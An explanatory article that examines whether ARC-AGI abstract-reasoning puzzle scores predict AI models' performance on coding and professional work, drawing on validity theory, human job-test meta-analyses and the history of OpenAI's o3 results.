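# Whether ARC-AGI scores predict performance on real software and professional work

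## What ARC-AGI tests and what it would mean to predict work

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests for artificial intelligence. The name combines the initials of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, the original set of puzzles, and artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that can learn whatever a person can. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a hidden rule, which the test-taker has to work out and apply to a new case. Solving them requires no language, factual knowledge or training in any trade. A nonprofit, the ARC Prize Foundation (ARC Prize), builds the tests, verifies the scores of commercial AI models and runs a yearly competition.

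AI companies publish ARC-AGI scores when they release a model, often on the same page as scores for programming and office work. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026, opens with a paragraph that includes both a score of 99.9% on the newest version of the test and a claim about handling "the most demanding professional work". Tables for professional tasks, coding and abstract reasoning appear below. ARC Prize notes that organisations cite its scores at product launches and start-ups cite them when raising money. A customer who reads such a page may well take the puzzle score as a sign of how useful the model will be for professional work. That inference needs evidence because the puzzles look nothing like such work.

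### How the puzzles work

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, introduced the puzzles in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Each puzzle consists of grids of at most 30 by 30 cells, in up to ten colours. The test-taker sees about three demonstration pairs, each with an input grid and the output grid that the puzzle's rule produces from it. The test-taker then gets another input grid and has to draw its output from scratch, including working out the height and width.

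This example puzzle is far easier than most real ARC-AGI puzzles. In the first demonstration, the input is a black three-by-three grid with one blue cell in the top left corner, and in the output the whole left column is blue. In the second, the input is the same black grid with one red cell in the middle of the bottom row, and in the output the whole middle column is red.

One pair would not determine the rule. The blue example fits both "paint the left column blue" and "let the colour run downwards". The red example rules out both, because its painted column is in the middle and its colour has spread upwards. The simplest remaining rule is that every coloured cell fills its column with its own colour. Suppose the test grid has three rows and four columns, with a green cell somewhere in the first column and a yellow cell somewhere in the last. The right answer is a grid of the same size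 with the first column green, the last yellow and the two between them black. Neither demonstration had four columns or two coloured cells, so a test-taker who copied an earlier output would fail.

An answer with even one wrong cell counts as wrong, and the score is the percentage of puzzles solved. The 2019 rules allowed three tries at each test grid, with no feedback beyond right or wrong.

The test has three versions. ARC-AGI-1 is the 2019 collection of 1,000 puzzles. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the grids but requires longer reasoning, with several steps in sequence or shapes that act as symbols. People need about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, according to ARC Prize's report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, replaces the static puzzles with small turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Nobody tells the player what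 the controls do or what counts as winning, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the two older versions as tests of "passive fluid intelligence". Psychologists use "fluid intelligence" for the ability to reason about new problems without relying on learned knowledge, and "crystallized intelligence" for the knowledge and skills a person already has.

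A puzzle no longer tests novelty once the test-taker has seen it, so ARC Prize publishes some of its puzzles and holds others back. Developers can use the public ones as they like. ARC Prize tests commercial models on a semi-private set, which it must send through each company's own interface. The companies agree not to retain the puzzles, but ARC Prize concedes that some may leak over time. The competition uses a separate private set that only a few trusted parties can access, and its entries run offline. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry of 2026 scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, a commercial model receives a puzzle and returns a grid, without web search or the ability to run code, and ARC Prize counts a single run.

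General models now score close to the maximum on both older versions. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 first on ARC-AGI-2 with 95.8%, in an entry dated 17 November 2026. The same model has 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, as do nine other entries since June. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 have risen quickly. In ARC Prize's review of its 2025 competition, the best verified score of any commercial model was 37.6%.

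How these figures compare with people depends on how the human score is defined. According to ARC Prize's technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people took the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and scored 97% and 98%. For ARC-AGI-2, the organisers gave each puzzle to between two and ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two of them solved it. ARC Prize lists the human score on ARC-AGI-2 as 100% on that basis, which doesn't mean that an ordinary person can solve every puzzle. The post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* calls the listing misleading and argues that ARC Prize's own paper implies a figure of about 53%. The best models now at least match both people's scores on ARC-AGI-1 and the 53% figure on ARC-AGI-2.

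### What Chollet set out to measure

Chollet started by objecting to how researchers tested AI. They measured skill at particular tasks, such as chess, and took high skill as a sign of intelligence. This is reasonable for people, because they have to learn chess, and the general ability a strong player used to learn it will probably help with other things. But a chess program may play well because its programmers built the skill in directly or trained it on enormous amounts of data, in which case its success reflects the intelligence of its makers.

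Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill, taking into account scope, priors, experience and generalization difficulty. Scope is the range of tasks used to judge the system, which can be as narrow as chess alone or as wide as everything a person could learn. Priors are what the system knows before it meets a task, and experience is the practice or data it gets on the task itself. Generalization difficulty is how much the situations in which the system must perform differ from its training examples.

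For a single task, and leaving aside the weights that Chollet attaches to tasks and to ways of teaching them, the formula comes down to a ratio:

intelligence = generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

A system rates highly if it reaches the required skill on a task very different from its training examples, with little prior knowledge and little practice. Chollet makes these three terms precise with algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string of symbols. Generalization difficulty, for instance, is the share of a full solution that is still missing from the shortest program that handles the training examples perfectly. In the painted-column puzzle, the shortest program for the blue example alone might be "paint the left column blue", which would leave out almost all of the real rule.

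Chollet designed the puzzles to fit this definition. To keep priors equal between people and machines, he restricted them to what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, which people seem to have from early childhood. It covers the understanding that objects hold together and persist, the understanding that some things pursue goals, and the basics of small numbers and simple geometry. To limit experience, he gave every puzzle its own rule and only a few demonstrations.

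An ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 score is the percentage of puzzles solved, not the ratio Chollet uses to define intelligence, and it leaves out the ratio's denominator. Chollet conceded that the test does not quantify generalization difficulty, and the score does not account for how many similar puzzles a model saw in training. That omission has become more serious, since *ARC-AGI-3* attributes part of the recent progress to models that have practised on such puzzles. Two models that both score 95% could therefore differ greatly in intelligence by Chollet's definition.

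One reason to expect ARC-AGI scores to bear on paid work is an argument Chollet made, with heavy hedging, in 2019. Chollet argued that a machine that solved the puzzles as well as people do could learn a complex task from a handful of demonstrations, and that since it would share people's basic priors, it should be able to do close to the human range of tasks. In support, Chollet pointed to intelligence tests, where people's scores correlate with success at all sorts of mental tasks. Chollet called these claims "highly speculative" and compared them to the hope, common in the 1970s, that progress at chess would bring progress at thinking in general. The argument is also in some tension with Chollet's own point about chess, that skill at one task is good evidence of general ability in people but poor evidence in machines. If that is right, the success of intelligence tests among people is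 weak support for a test of machines.

The main reason to doubt that ARC-AGI scores predict performance at work is that the puzzles leave out much of what work involves. Programmers and accountants rely on years of learned knowledge, which ARC-AGI excludes on purpose. They spend hours or weeks on jobs with vague instructions, and other people decide whether the result is good enough, whereas an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle takes a person five minutes and has one correct answer. The newer interactive games are closer to real work than these static puzzles, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that even the games' fixed rules and closed-ended goals do not represent "the complexity and open-endedness of the real world".

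Chollet listed "Test validity is not established" among the test's weaknesses, where validity means how well test scores predict performance at other activities. He proposed statistical studies on large numbers of people, like those psychologists carry out for intelligence tests. Once machines could solve the puzzles, researchers could also study how far the machines' scores translated into usefulness on real tasks. Elsewhere in the paper, he required the designers of any good intelligence benchmark to collect data on how closely high scores correlate with success at a variety of tasks outside the test. In 2019, the human evidence came from only three people, all with high IQs, and each puzzle had been solved by at least one of them.

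### Three kinds of validity and one statistic

Psychologists who design tests distinguish several kinds of validity, and three of them matter for ARC-AGI. Construct validity is whether a test measures the quality it is meant to measure. ARC-AGI has it if a high score reflects an ability to reason about new problems rather than mostly practice with coloured grids. Predictive validity is whether scores predict performance on something other than the test, such as fixing bugs. Discriminant validity is whether a test's results differ from those of tests for other qualities. If ARC-AGI ranked models in exactly the same order as a general knowledge quiz, it would be hard to argue that it measured fluid intelligence in particular.

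A test can have one of these without the others. A model's release date predicts fairly well how well it writes code, since newer models tend to be better at almost everything, but the date doesn't measure any ability. This is the main reason correlations between AI benchmarks can mislead. Nearly any two tests will rank models similarly if some are from 2023 and others from 2026. An ARC-AGI score is useful to a buyer only if it adds something to what they would already guess from the model's age, price and maker.

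Researchers usually measure agreement between two tests with a rank correlation. They list the same models in order on each test, number them from best to worst, and compare the numbers. The usual version, Spearman's coefficient, is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The sum runs over all the models. A value of 1 means the two tests give the same order, −1 means that one order is the reverse of the other, and values near 0 mean there is little relation. The formula assumes no ties. Where there are ties, statisticians give the tied models their average rank and compute an ordinary correlation between the ranks.

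Five of the models in the GPT-6 Astra announcement have scores on both ARC-AGI-2 and two coding tests, DeepSWE and FrontierCode, which is enough for a worked example. The ranks are in brackets.

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | DeepSWE v1.1 | FrontierCode 1.1 Main |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% (1) | 74.1% (1) | 53.3% (3) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% (2) | 72.7% (3) | 47.5% (5) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% (3) | 73.7% (2) | 53.4% (2) |
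| Claude Fable 5.1 | 90.0% (4) | 67.4% (5) | 50.9% (4) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% (5) | 69.9% (4) | 53.5% (1) |

Four models differ by one rank each between ARC-AGI-2 and DeepSWE, so Σd² is 4 and the rank correlation ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, which looks like strong agreement. Between ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierCode, Σd² is 30 and ρ is 1 − 180/120 = −0.5, so the models that do better on the puzzles tend to do worse on the code.

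Neither figure deserves much trust. Five models can be ranked in 120 different orders, and eight of those would give a correlation of 0.8 or more, so chance alone would produce such a result about one time in fifteen. The negative figure is even less reliable. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 are only 0.2 percentage points apart on FrontierCode, but if they traded places the correlation would go from −0.5 to 0.3, because ranks ignore the size of the gaps between scores. A reliable estimate would need many more models, with scores spread over a wide range.

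That range is shrinking. ARC-AGI-1 can no longer separate the leading models, with ten entries tied at 98.5%. Any correlation also depends on which models are included. One of ARC Prize's criteria for its verified leaderboard is that a commercial model's provider earn more than $10 million a month from its interface. ARC Prize reasons that paying customers push developers towards models that work in general rather than ones that only do well on a test. This makes sense as a safeguard, but it also means that most models on the leaderboard have already proved useful to somebody. A correlation computed from them may not hold for a system built only to solve the puzzles.

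### Four measures of work

Testing whether ARC-AGI scores predict performance at work also requires a measure of that performance. Comparisons with ARC-AGI most often use four measures, which differ a good deal in what counts as work.

SWE-bench tests software repair. Its designers, based mainly at Princeton University, collected problems that users had reported in open-source Python projects, together with the fixes that the projects' programmers wrote. A model receives the code and the problem report and has to change the code. Its fix counts if the project's automatic tests that failed because of the bug now pass and the rest still pass. The score is the percentage of problems the model fixes. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 problems that human engineers checked for fairness, and SWE-bench Pro is a harder successor that requires larger changes. A fix may pass the tests but still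 be too clumsy for a project's maintainers to accept.

OpenAI built GDPval to cover a wider range of office work. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own jobs, such as a legal brief, a nursing care plan or a financial spreadsheet. Other professionals from the same field compare the model's product with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. The headline score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. Fortune (2025) reported scores of 38.8% for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 70.9% for GPT-5.2, released that December. These scores reflect the quality of the work on tasks that came with full instructions, not the share of a job that a model can do.

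The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, is closer to the market because it uses projects that freelancers had already completed for pay. The projects come from fields such as architecture, video and game development, and many took days of work. An AI system gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the freelancer's. The percentage of projects that meet this standard is called the automation rate. Scores are far lower than on GDPval because one serious flaw is usually enough to fail a project.

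METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, expresses a model's ability as a length of time. Its researchers measure how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, most of them in software, and record which tasks the model completes, mostly with automatic grading. They then fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. A two-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may finish in minutes.

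"Practical work" could mean a patch that passes its tests, a document that an expert prefers, or a finished project that a client would pay for. ARC-AGI might predict one of these but not another. Comparisons over time are also difficult because companies change the tests they report. The GPT-6 Astra tables contain neither SWE-bench nor GDPval. By the time OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* used the heading "A new standard for professional work", the benchmarks that had supported such claims a year earlier were no longer the ones usually reported.

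### Correlation, transfer and harm

People who ask whether ARC-AGI matters for practical work may mean any of three questions, each of which needs a different kind of evidence.

One question is whether the model with the higher ARC-AGI score is usually better at programming or analysis. Answering it requires ARC-AGI scores and measures of work performance for many models, preferably of about the same age. The two could correlate even if the puzzles require no skill that is useful at work, because a company that spends more on training may get a model that is better at both.

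Whether training on puzzles improves performance at work is a causal question about transfer, which is improvement on one kind of task that comes from training on another. Leaderboards are of little use for answering it. Researchers need an experiment in which they train one copy of a model on puzzles, leave another copy alone or train it on something else, and then give both the same practical tasks. Transfer could exist without much correlation between released models' puzzle and work scores, and the scores could also correlate without transfer. Chollet guessed that practicing on the training puzzles would not even raise people's scores on the test puzzles, but he noted that this would have to be checked.

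Training on ARC puzzles might also harm a model's other abilities, such as following long instructions or writing working code, because the changes to its internal settings that help with grids could make it worse at other tasks. Chollet raised a more general worry in 2019, writing that pursuing a single metric often means sacrificing whatever the metric leaves out. The example was Kaggle, a website for machine learning contests that also hosts the ARC Prize competition, where the winning models are often so specialised that nobody can use them on the real version of the problem. Such a model may have lost practical ability during training, or it may never have had any, and only testing the same model before and after training can show a loss.

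## Human reasoning tests and job performance

Many employers give job applicants reasoning tests, and psychologists have compared the scores with job performance. The tests usually mix verbal, numerical and spatial questions, which psychologists combine into a single score for general cognitive ability. People with higher scores tend to be better at their jobs. This is the best-documented case of abstract questions predicting performance in practical work. Chollet drew on findings of this kind in 2019 when he argued that a machine able to solve ARC puzzles would be useful.

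### How well the tests predict job performance

People usually cite a correlation of 0.51 (computed from scores, not ranks), from a 1998 review by the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. That figure is the result of adjusting a lower observed average upward twice. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues reconstructed the adjustments in 2022 in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*.

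Hunter started from studies of a test battery that the US Employment Service used for decades. Among jobs of medium complexity, test scores had an average correlation of 0.28 with supervisors' ratings of the same workers. But these ratings are an unreliable measure of performance, because two supervisors often disagree about the same worker. Hunter assumed a correlation of 0.60 between raters. The standard correction for this unreliability divides the observed correlation by the square root of the correlation between raters, which raises 0.28 to 0.36 (0.28 ÷ √0.60).

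The other adjustment was for range restriction. If a company hires only applicants with high scores, its employees will have similar scores, and the test will seem to predict job performance poorly among them even if it would have predicted it well among all the applicants. Hunter estimated that applicants' scores were spread 1.5 times as widely as employees'. Correcting for this raised the correlation by another 42%, to 0.51.

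Sackett and colleagues accept the first adjustment and reject the second. Most of these studies tested people who already had their jobs, and no employer had used the scores for hiring. Hiring could therefore have narrowed the range of scores only to the extent that the methods employers did use, such as interviews, favoured the same people as the test. Such a method would need a correlation of at least 0.80 with the test to narrow the range as much as Hunter assumed. The highest correlations Sackett and colleagues could find between hiring methods were around 0.50, and at that level the correction is usually below 10%. They left the correction out, included jobs of all complexity levels, added newer American studies and two European meta-analyses, and got a weighted average correlation of 0.31.

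The studies behind the American figures are old. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) is a meta-analysis of studies from this century only, with 153 samples and 40,740 people. The average correlation was 0.16 as observed and 0.22 after correction.

Squaring the correlation r between test scores and job performance gives the share of the variation in performance that test scores account for. If scores and performance both follow bell curves, r also gives the chance that the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen workers is the better worker. That chance is ½ + arcsin(r)/π, compared with 50% for guessing.

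| Estimate | Observed correlation | Corrected correlation | Variation explained | Higher scorer is the better worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Hunter (1998) | 0.28 | 0.51 | 26% | 67% |
| Sackett and colleagues | 0.21 to 0.29 | 0.31 | 10% | 60% |
| *A Contemporary Look* | 0.16 | 0.22 | 5% | 57% |

The last two columns use the corrected correlations, so they describe performance as a perfect rater would see it.

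Some psychologists reject the lower estimates. *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* defends range corrections even for studies of current employees. *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* objects that the new average ignores job complexity, and that the people in these studies may well have been selected for mental ability, since employers have long treated it as one of the most important things to hire for. Job complexity could matter for software engineering if reasoning counts for more in complex jobs. The dispute was still going in September 2025, when Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues published *In defence of cognitive ability testing*.

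The critics are probably right that the 0.31 estimate is a little low for the older studies, and Sackett and colleagues say that some range restriction is likely. An estimate of 0.51 is much harder to justify, because employers would need to have selected people almost as if they had seen the test scores.

Even the highest estimate leaves about three quarters of the variation in job performance unexplained. Some methods tied to a specific job predict performance better than general ability tests do. Sackett and colleagues estimate correlations with job performance of 0.42 for structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same planned questions, and 0.40 for tests of job-specific knowledge. The correlation for work samples, in which applicants carry out part of the job, is 0.33, only slightly higher than for ability tests. SWE-bench and GDPval are roughly work samples for AI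 models, so the human evidence gives no reason to prefer a puzzle score when scores on such tests are available.

### Why the correlation exists in people

People who are good at one kind of reasoning are usually good at others, even when the questions look quite different. In *EEG Correlates of Verbal and Perceptual Reasoning* (2026), for example, scores on a largely verbal intelligence test and one made up of figures had a correlation of 0.75. The exact number means little because it comes from a single group of people who scored well above average, but the pattern is one of the most familiar in psychology.

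Reasoning ability also helps people learn their jobs. In the figures that Schmidt and Hunter collected, general ability correlated at 0.48 with job knowledge. An accountant who learns quickly will know more accounting after five years than a colleague who learns slowly, and will probably do better work as a result. A puzzle about shapes is informative even though it doesn't resemble accounting, because it measures an ability that the accountant uses to learn the job.

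This explanation assumes that people have similar brains, had broadly similar early experiences, and have rarely spent years practising shape puzzles. None of this holds for AI models. A company can train a model on a million coloured grids and very little code, or on a great deal of code and no grids. Models also learn in a different order. A model picks up most of what it knows about accounting during training, before anyone gives it a new puzzle, so its skill at working out a new rule from three examples may have played no part in that learning.

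If models' scores on puzzles and on work rise together, that may only reflect how companies currently build models, and the link could disappear if companies changed their training data.

Psychologists widely accept Raven's Progressive Matrices as a measure of fluid intelligence in people. Each question is a three-by-three array of shapes with the last one missing, and the test-taker picks the missing shape from several options. But computer programs can often do very well on questions of this type after training on large collections of them, frequently by exploiting superficial regularities in the data, as Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) recount in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which scores AI systems on a broad set of human abilities, therefore gives Raven's matrices little weight. A system that beats 90% of people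 on both a visual and a verbal version earns four percentage points towards its overall score. The paper treats the matrices as a direct measure of one kind of reasoning rather than a strong sign of overall intelligence.

Others have applied the human findings to machines more freely. In *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence*, McPherson (2021) compared ways of testing for general AI and rated ARC and similar benchmarks above single-task tests. McPherson cited validity as one reason, arguing that researchers can show statistically that an agent's results correlate with its performance on future tests, but offered no such data for any AI system.

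*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) takes the more cautious view, which seems right. It argues that when researchers adapt human test batteries for machines, it is an open question whether the items measure the same property in a machine as in a person, and whether a score means the same thing for two differently built systems. More data on people cannot settle either question. Similar doubts apply to the ARC tests. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), which compares people and reasoning models on ARC-style puzzles, criticises the common assumption that a model's accuracy is a good proxy for its competence.

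### What practice does to the scores

Practice can weaken the link between test scores and job performance even in people. People who retake a type of ability test or get coaching for it usually score higher, but they mostly improve only on that type of test. Working-memory training has similar results. In a typical exercise, people watch a sequence of items and say whether each one matches the item two or three places back. They get much better at the exercise and often somewhat better at similar ones (near transfer). Improvement in general reasoning or schoolwork (far transfer) is small or absent when researchers compare them with people who spent the time on another activity.

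Suppose coaching moves an applicant from the middle of the field into the top fifth on a reasoning test without making them better at the job. An employer who relies on the old correlation between scores and job performance will overestimate that applicant. The test might still rank applicants sensibly if they all had equal coaching. Scores are most misleading when some applicants have practiced a lot and others not at all, and the employer can't tell which. Buyers of AI models are often in that position because companies rarely disclose how many ARC-style puzzles a model was trained on.

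People seem to improve little at ARC puzzles with practice, at least over a couple of hours. Ahn and colleagues gave 75 puzzles from the public ARC-AGI-1 training set to 260 people, 40 of them under supervision and 220 online. Each person had the usual three tries at each puzzle. Average accuracy was about 90% in the supervised group and 80% online, after the researchers excluded online participants who solved ten puzzles or fewer. During the session, people started drawing their answers sooner, but their accuracy fell slightly. The researchers suggest that participants were getting used to the format without getting better at working out rules.

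This fits Chollet's guess that practice on the training puzzles would not help people with the test puzzles, but the support is weak. Tiredness could have hidden some learning, online participants earned only $5 plus 10 to 20 cents per solved puzzle, and the researchers had picked puzzles to minimize overlap between their rules. The study also didn't test whether the practice helped with anything other than ARC.

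### What is known about people's ARC scores

People's ARC scores vary, as they must for ARC to predict job performance. *Fast and flexible* (2021), an early study, gave each person ten puzzles drawn from 40 of the public training puzzles. The average score was 83.8%, and the most common result was ten out of ten.

*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) extended this to all 800 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The researchers recruited 1,729 people online and gave most of them five puzzles each, with three tries per puzzle. People solved 76.2% of the training puzzles on average and 64.2% of the harder evaluation puzzles, far below the 97% and 98% that ARC Prize's two testers scored on the private set. On the evaluation puzzles, about a third of participants solved everything they tried and a sixth solved nothing.

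Many participants dropped out, including 242 of the 946 working on the evaluation puzzles. The true average for that set could be anywhere from 55.9% to 68.9%, depending on how the missing answers would have turned out. LeGris and colleagues also stress that their averages describe internet workers paid at a particular rate, not human ability in general. Of the 800 puzzles, 790 were solved by at least one person, although only about ten people tried each one.

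The H-ARC data are of little use for predicting anything about individuals. With only five puzzles per person and an average success rate of 64%, luck alone gives each person's score a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The paper describes participants' age and gender but does not compare scores with education or occupation.

ARC Prize did make a comparison of that kind for its harder test. Its technical report *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) describes in-person sessions with 407 people, who received $115 to $150 for 90 minutes plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. They made 13,405 attempts at candidate puzzles, and 62% succeeded. Participants differed considerably in speed and accuracy. ARC Prize compared their performance with their answers to a background survey and found no clear, statistically significant relationship with any factor recorded for all participants, including occupation,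 industry, technical experience, programming proficiency, mathematical background and aptitude for puzzles. The report does not name education among these factors, though it refers to "various other measured attributes".

*ARC-AGI-2* gives no coefficients, so the size of any relationship is unknown. But for a self-rating such as programming proficiency, an ordinary significance test on 407 people would detect a correlation of about 0.1 or more. If ARC Prize ran such tests on the whole group, people who rated themselves better programmers could have had at most a slight advantage. Occupation is harder to judge because dividing 407 people among many occupations leaves few in each.

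ARC Prize takes the result as a sign that the puzzles assess general problem-solving rather than specialised knowledge. It is reasonable to conclude that they don't test specialised knowledge, since programmers apparently gain little from knowing how to program. But the result doesn't show that the puzzles assess general problem-solving, because scores on a test that measured nothing important would also be unrelated to people's backgrounds. The result may even count slightly against that claim. People who do well on reasoning tests are more likely to go into mathematical and technical fields, so people in those fields should probably score at least modestly higher on a good test of general reasoning.

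None of this is evidence about job performance, since long programming experience doesn't guarantee skill. Nobody appears to have published the large validity study on people that Chollet called for in 2019. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests on 458 people with varied education, incomes and jobs, but does not break down their scores by background.

If ARC scores correlated with job performance about as strongly as ordinary ability tests do in this century's studies (an observed correlation of 0.16), such a study would need roughly 300 workers to have an 80% chance of detecting the correlation. ARC Prize has already tested more people than that on each of the two newer versions of the test, but has not published any measure of how good they are at their jobs.

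## OpenAI's o3 and the claim that ARC-AGI announced coding agents

ARC Prize's main argument that its puzzles are relevant to practical work rests on the recent history of AI models, not on studies of people. In December 2024, OpenAI's model o3 scored far higher on ARC-AGI-1 than any earlier commercial model. Over the following year, AI tools that write software found a large market. ARC Prize argues that o3's score signalled the rise of these tools.

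### The December 2024 result

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, four months before customers could use it. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), an early version solved 75.7% of the 100 semi-private puzzles within the public leaderboard's $10,000 cost limit. It solved 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI's earlier models had taken four years to get from 0% (GPT-3) to 5% (GPT-4o).

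o3 is a reasoning model, which means that it writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. In the cheaper test it made six separate attempts at each puzzle and produced about 335,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per puzzle. In the expensive one it made 1,024 attempts and produced about 57 million tokens. ARC Prize now estimates the costs at $26 and $4,560 per puzzle, based on what OpenAI later charged for a related model. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

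OpenAI had trained this version on 75% of the public training puzzles. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so it could not tell how much the training had contributed to the score. Chollet nonetheless called the result "a genuine breakthrough" and wrote that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered. He also wrote that o3 was not yet AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He added that it might score below 30% on the forthcoming ARC-AGI-2.

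### The version that customers got

The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) explains that the released model accepted images as well as text, had less computation for each answer, and had extra tuning for chat and other products. OpenAI said it had not trained this version directly on ARC puzzles, though ARC Prize thought the model had probably been exposed to some of them, since they are public.

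The released o3 scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. On ARC-AGI-2 it scored 1.9% and 2.9%, far below even Chollet's pessimistic guess for the early version. At the high setting it answered only 37 of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, too few for ARC Prize to rank it. Two months later, ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* reported a complete run, which scored 60.8% on ARC-AGI-1, at 50 cents per puzzle, and 6.5% on ARC-AGI-2. The gap between 60.8% and the earlier 75.7% could come from the missing practice, the smaller computing budget or the product tuning, but too much changed at once to separate their effects.

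The released model was still a clear improvement for programmers. OpenAI (2025) reported that, in evaluations by outside experts, it made 20% fewer major errors than its predecessor o1 on difficult real-world tasks, with programming among its strongest areas. OpenAI also claimed a record on SWE-bench for a model without custom-built software around it. On the same day, it launched Codex CLI, a coding agent that runs on the user's own computer. OpenAI had a commercial interest in these claims, but METR's measurements also show an improvement. METR (2026) puts o3's time horizon at 121 minutes, twice that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released two months earlier.

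### ARC Prize's claim of predictive power

ARC Prize makes its case in a section of *ARC-AGI-3* headed "Predictive power". It starts with pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection. Between 2019 and 2024, companies improved their models mainly by using more data and computation at this stage. Scores on most benchmarks kept rising, but scores on ARC-AGI-1 hardly moved. ARC Prize argues that this is because a model with pretraining alone can only recall or blend patterns from its training data, which doesn't help with a puzzle whose rule is new. It adds that such models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026.

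OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3, then made progress on the puzzles. ARC Prize takes this as the first sign of fluid intelligence in a language model, and writes that ARC-AGI-1 was at the time "the only benchmark to precisely identify" its arrival. Reasoning models kept improving during 2025, and scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose as they did. According to ARC Prize, the same reasoning ability made possible coding tools that customers paid for, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It concludes that the great achievement of the first two versions of the test was "signaling and quantifying" these advances between late 2024 and late 2025.

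ARC Prize published this account in April 2026, when coding tools were already widely known to be successful, so its earlier posts are better evidence of what people could have predicted from the scores. In December 2024, Chollet advised readers to plan for o3's abilities to become competitive with human work fairly soon. He was predicting that abilities like those o3 had shown on the puzzles would get cheaper, and his post did not mention coding agents.

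By June 2025, ARC Prize was less confident. It saw "a weaker degree of product-market fit", meaning weaker demand from customers, for reasoning models than for ordinary language models. It noted that many users did not prefer o3 to the older GPT-4o, and that the automation company Zapier was growing quickly with ordinary models. It also counted Codex and Claude Code as evidence for this view, because their designs were so different for products that did the same job. Ten months later, it cited the same two products as evidence that reasoning models had found a market.

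The track record is also very short, since ARC Prize describes only two transitions, the arrival of reasoning models and their improvement during 2025, and both involve the same technology. Two successes are weak evidence of a test's reliability without a count of its false alarms, and there is at least one possible false alarm. In ARC Prize's 2024 competition, the winning score on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles rose to 53.5%, from about 30% the year before. The winners had built their systems for the puzzles, and no new kind of practical tool followed from the higher score.

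### Which scores moved first

If ARC-AGI-1 was an early sign of coding ability, its scores should have risen before scores on programming tests. The table compares results on the two ARC-AGI tests with SWE-bench Verified scores and METR's time horizon. The later ARC-AGI scores come from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that attempt the puzzles. The Claude 4 scores on SWE-bench come from Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues*, which compiles Anthropic's announcements. The final time horizon is from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. A dash means the comparison does not use a figure, though one may exist.

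| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | SWE-bench Verified | METR time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | near 0% | – | – | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5% | – | about 31% | 5 minutes |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 18% | – | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | October 2024 | – | – | 50.8% | – |
| o3, early version | December 2024 | 75.7% to 87.5% | – | 71.7% | – |
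| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | – | – | – | 60 minutes |
| o3, as released | April 2025 | 41% to 60.8% | 1.9% to 6.5% | – | 121 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 40% | 5.9% | 72.7% | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 35.7% | 8.6% | – | 101 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | – | 37.6% | 80.9% | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 93.0% | 68.8% | 81.4% | about 12 hours |

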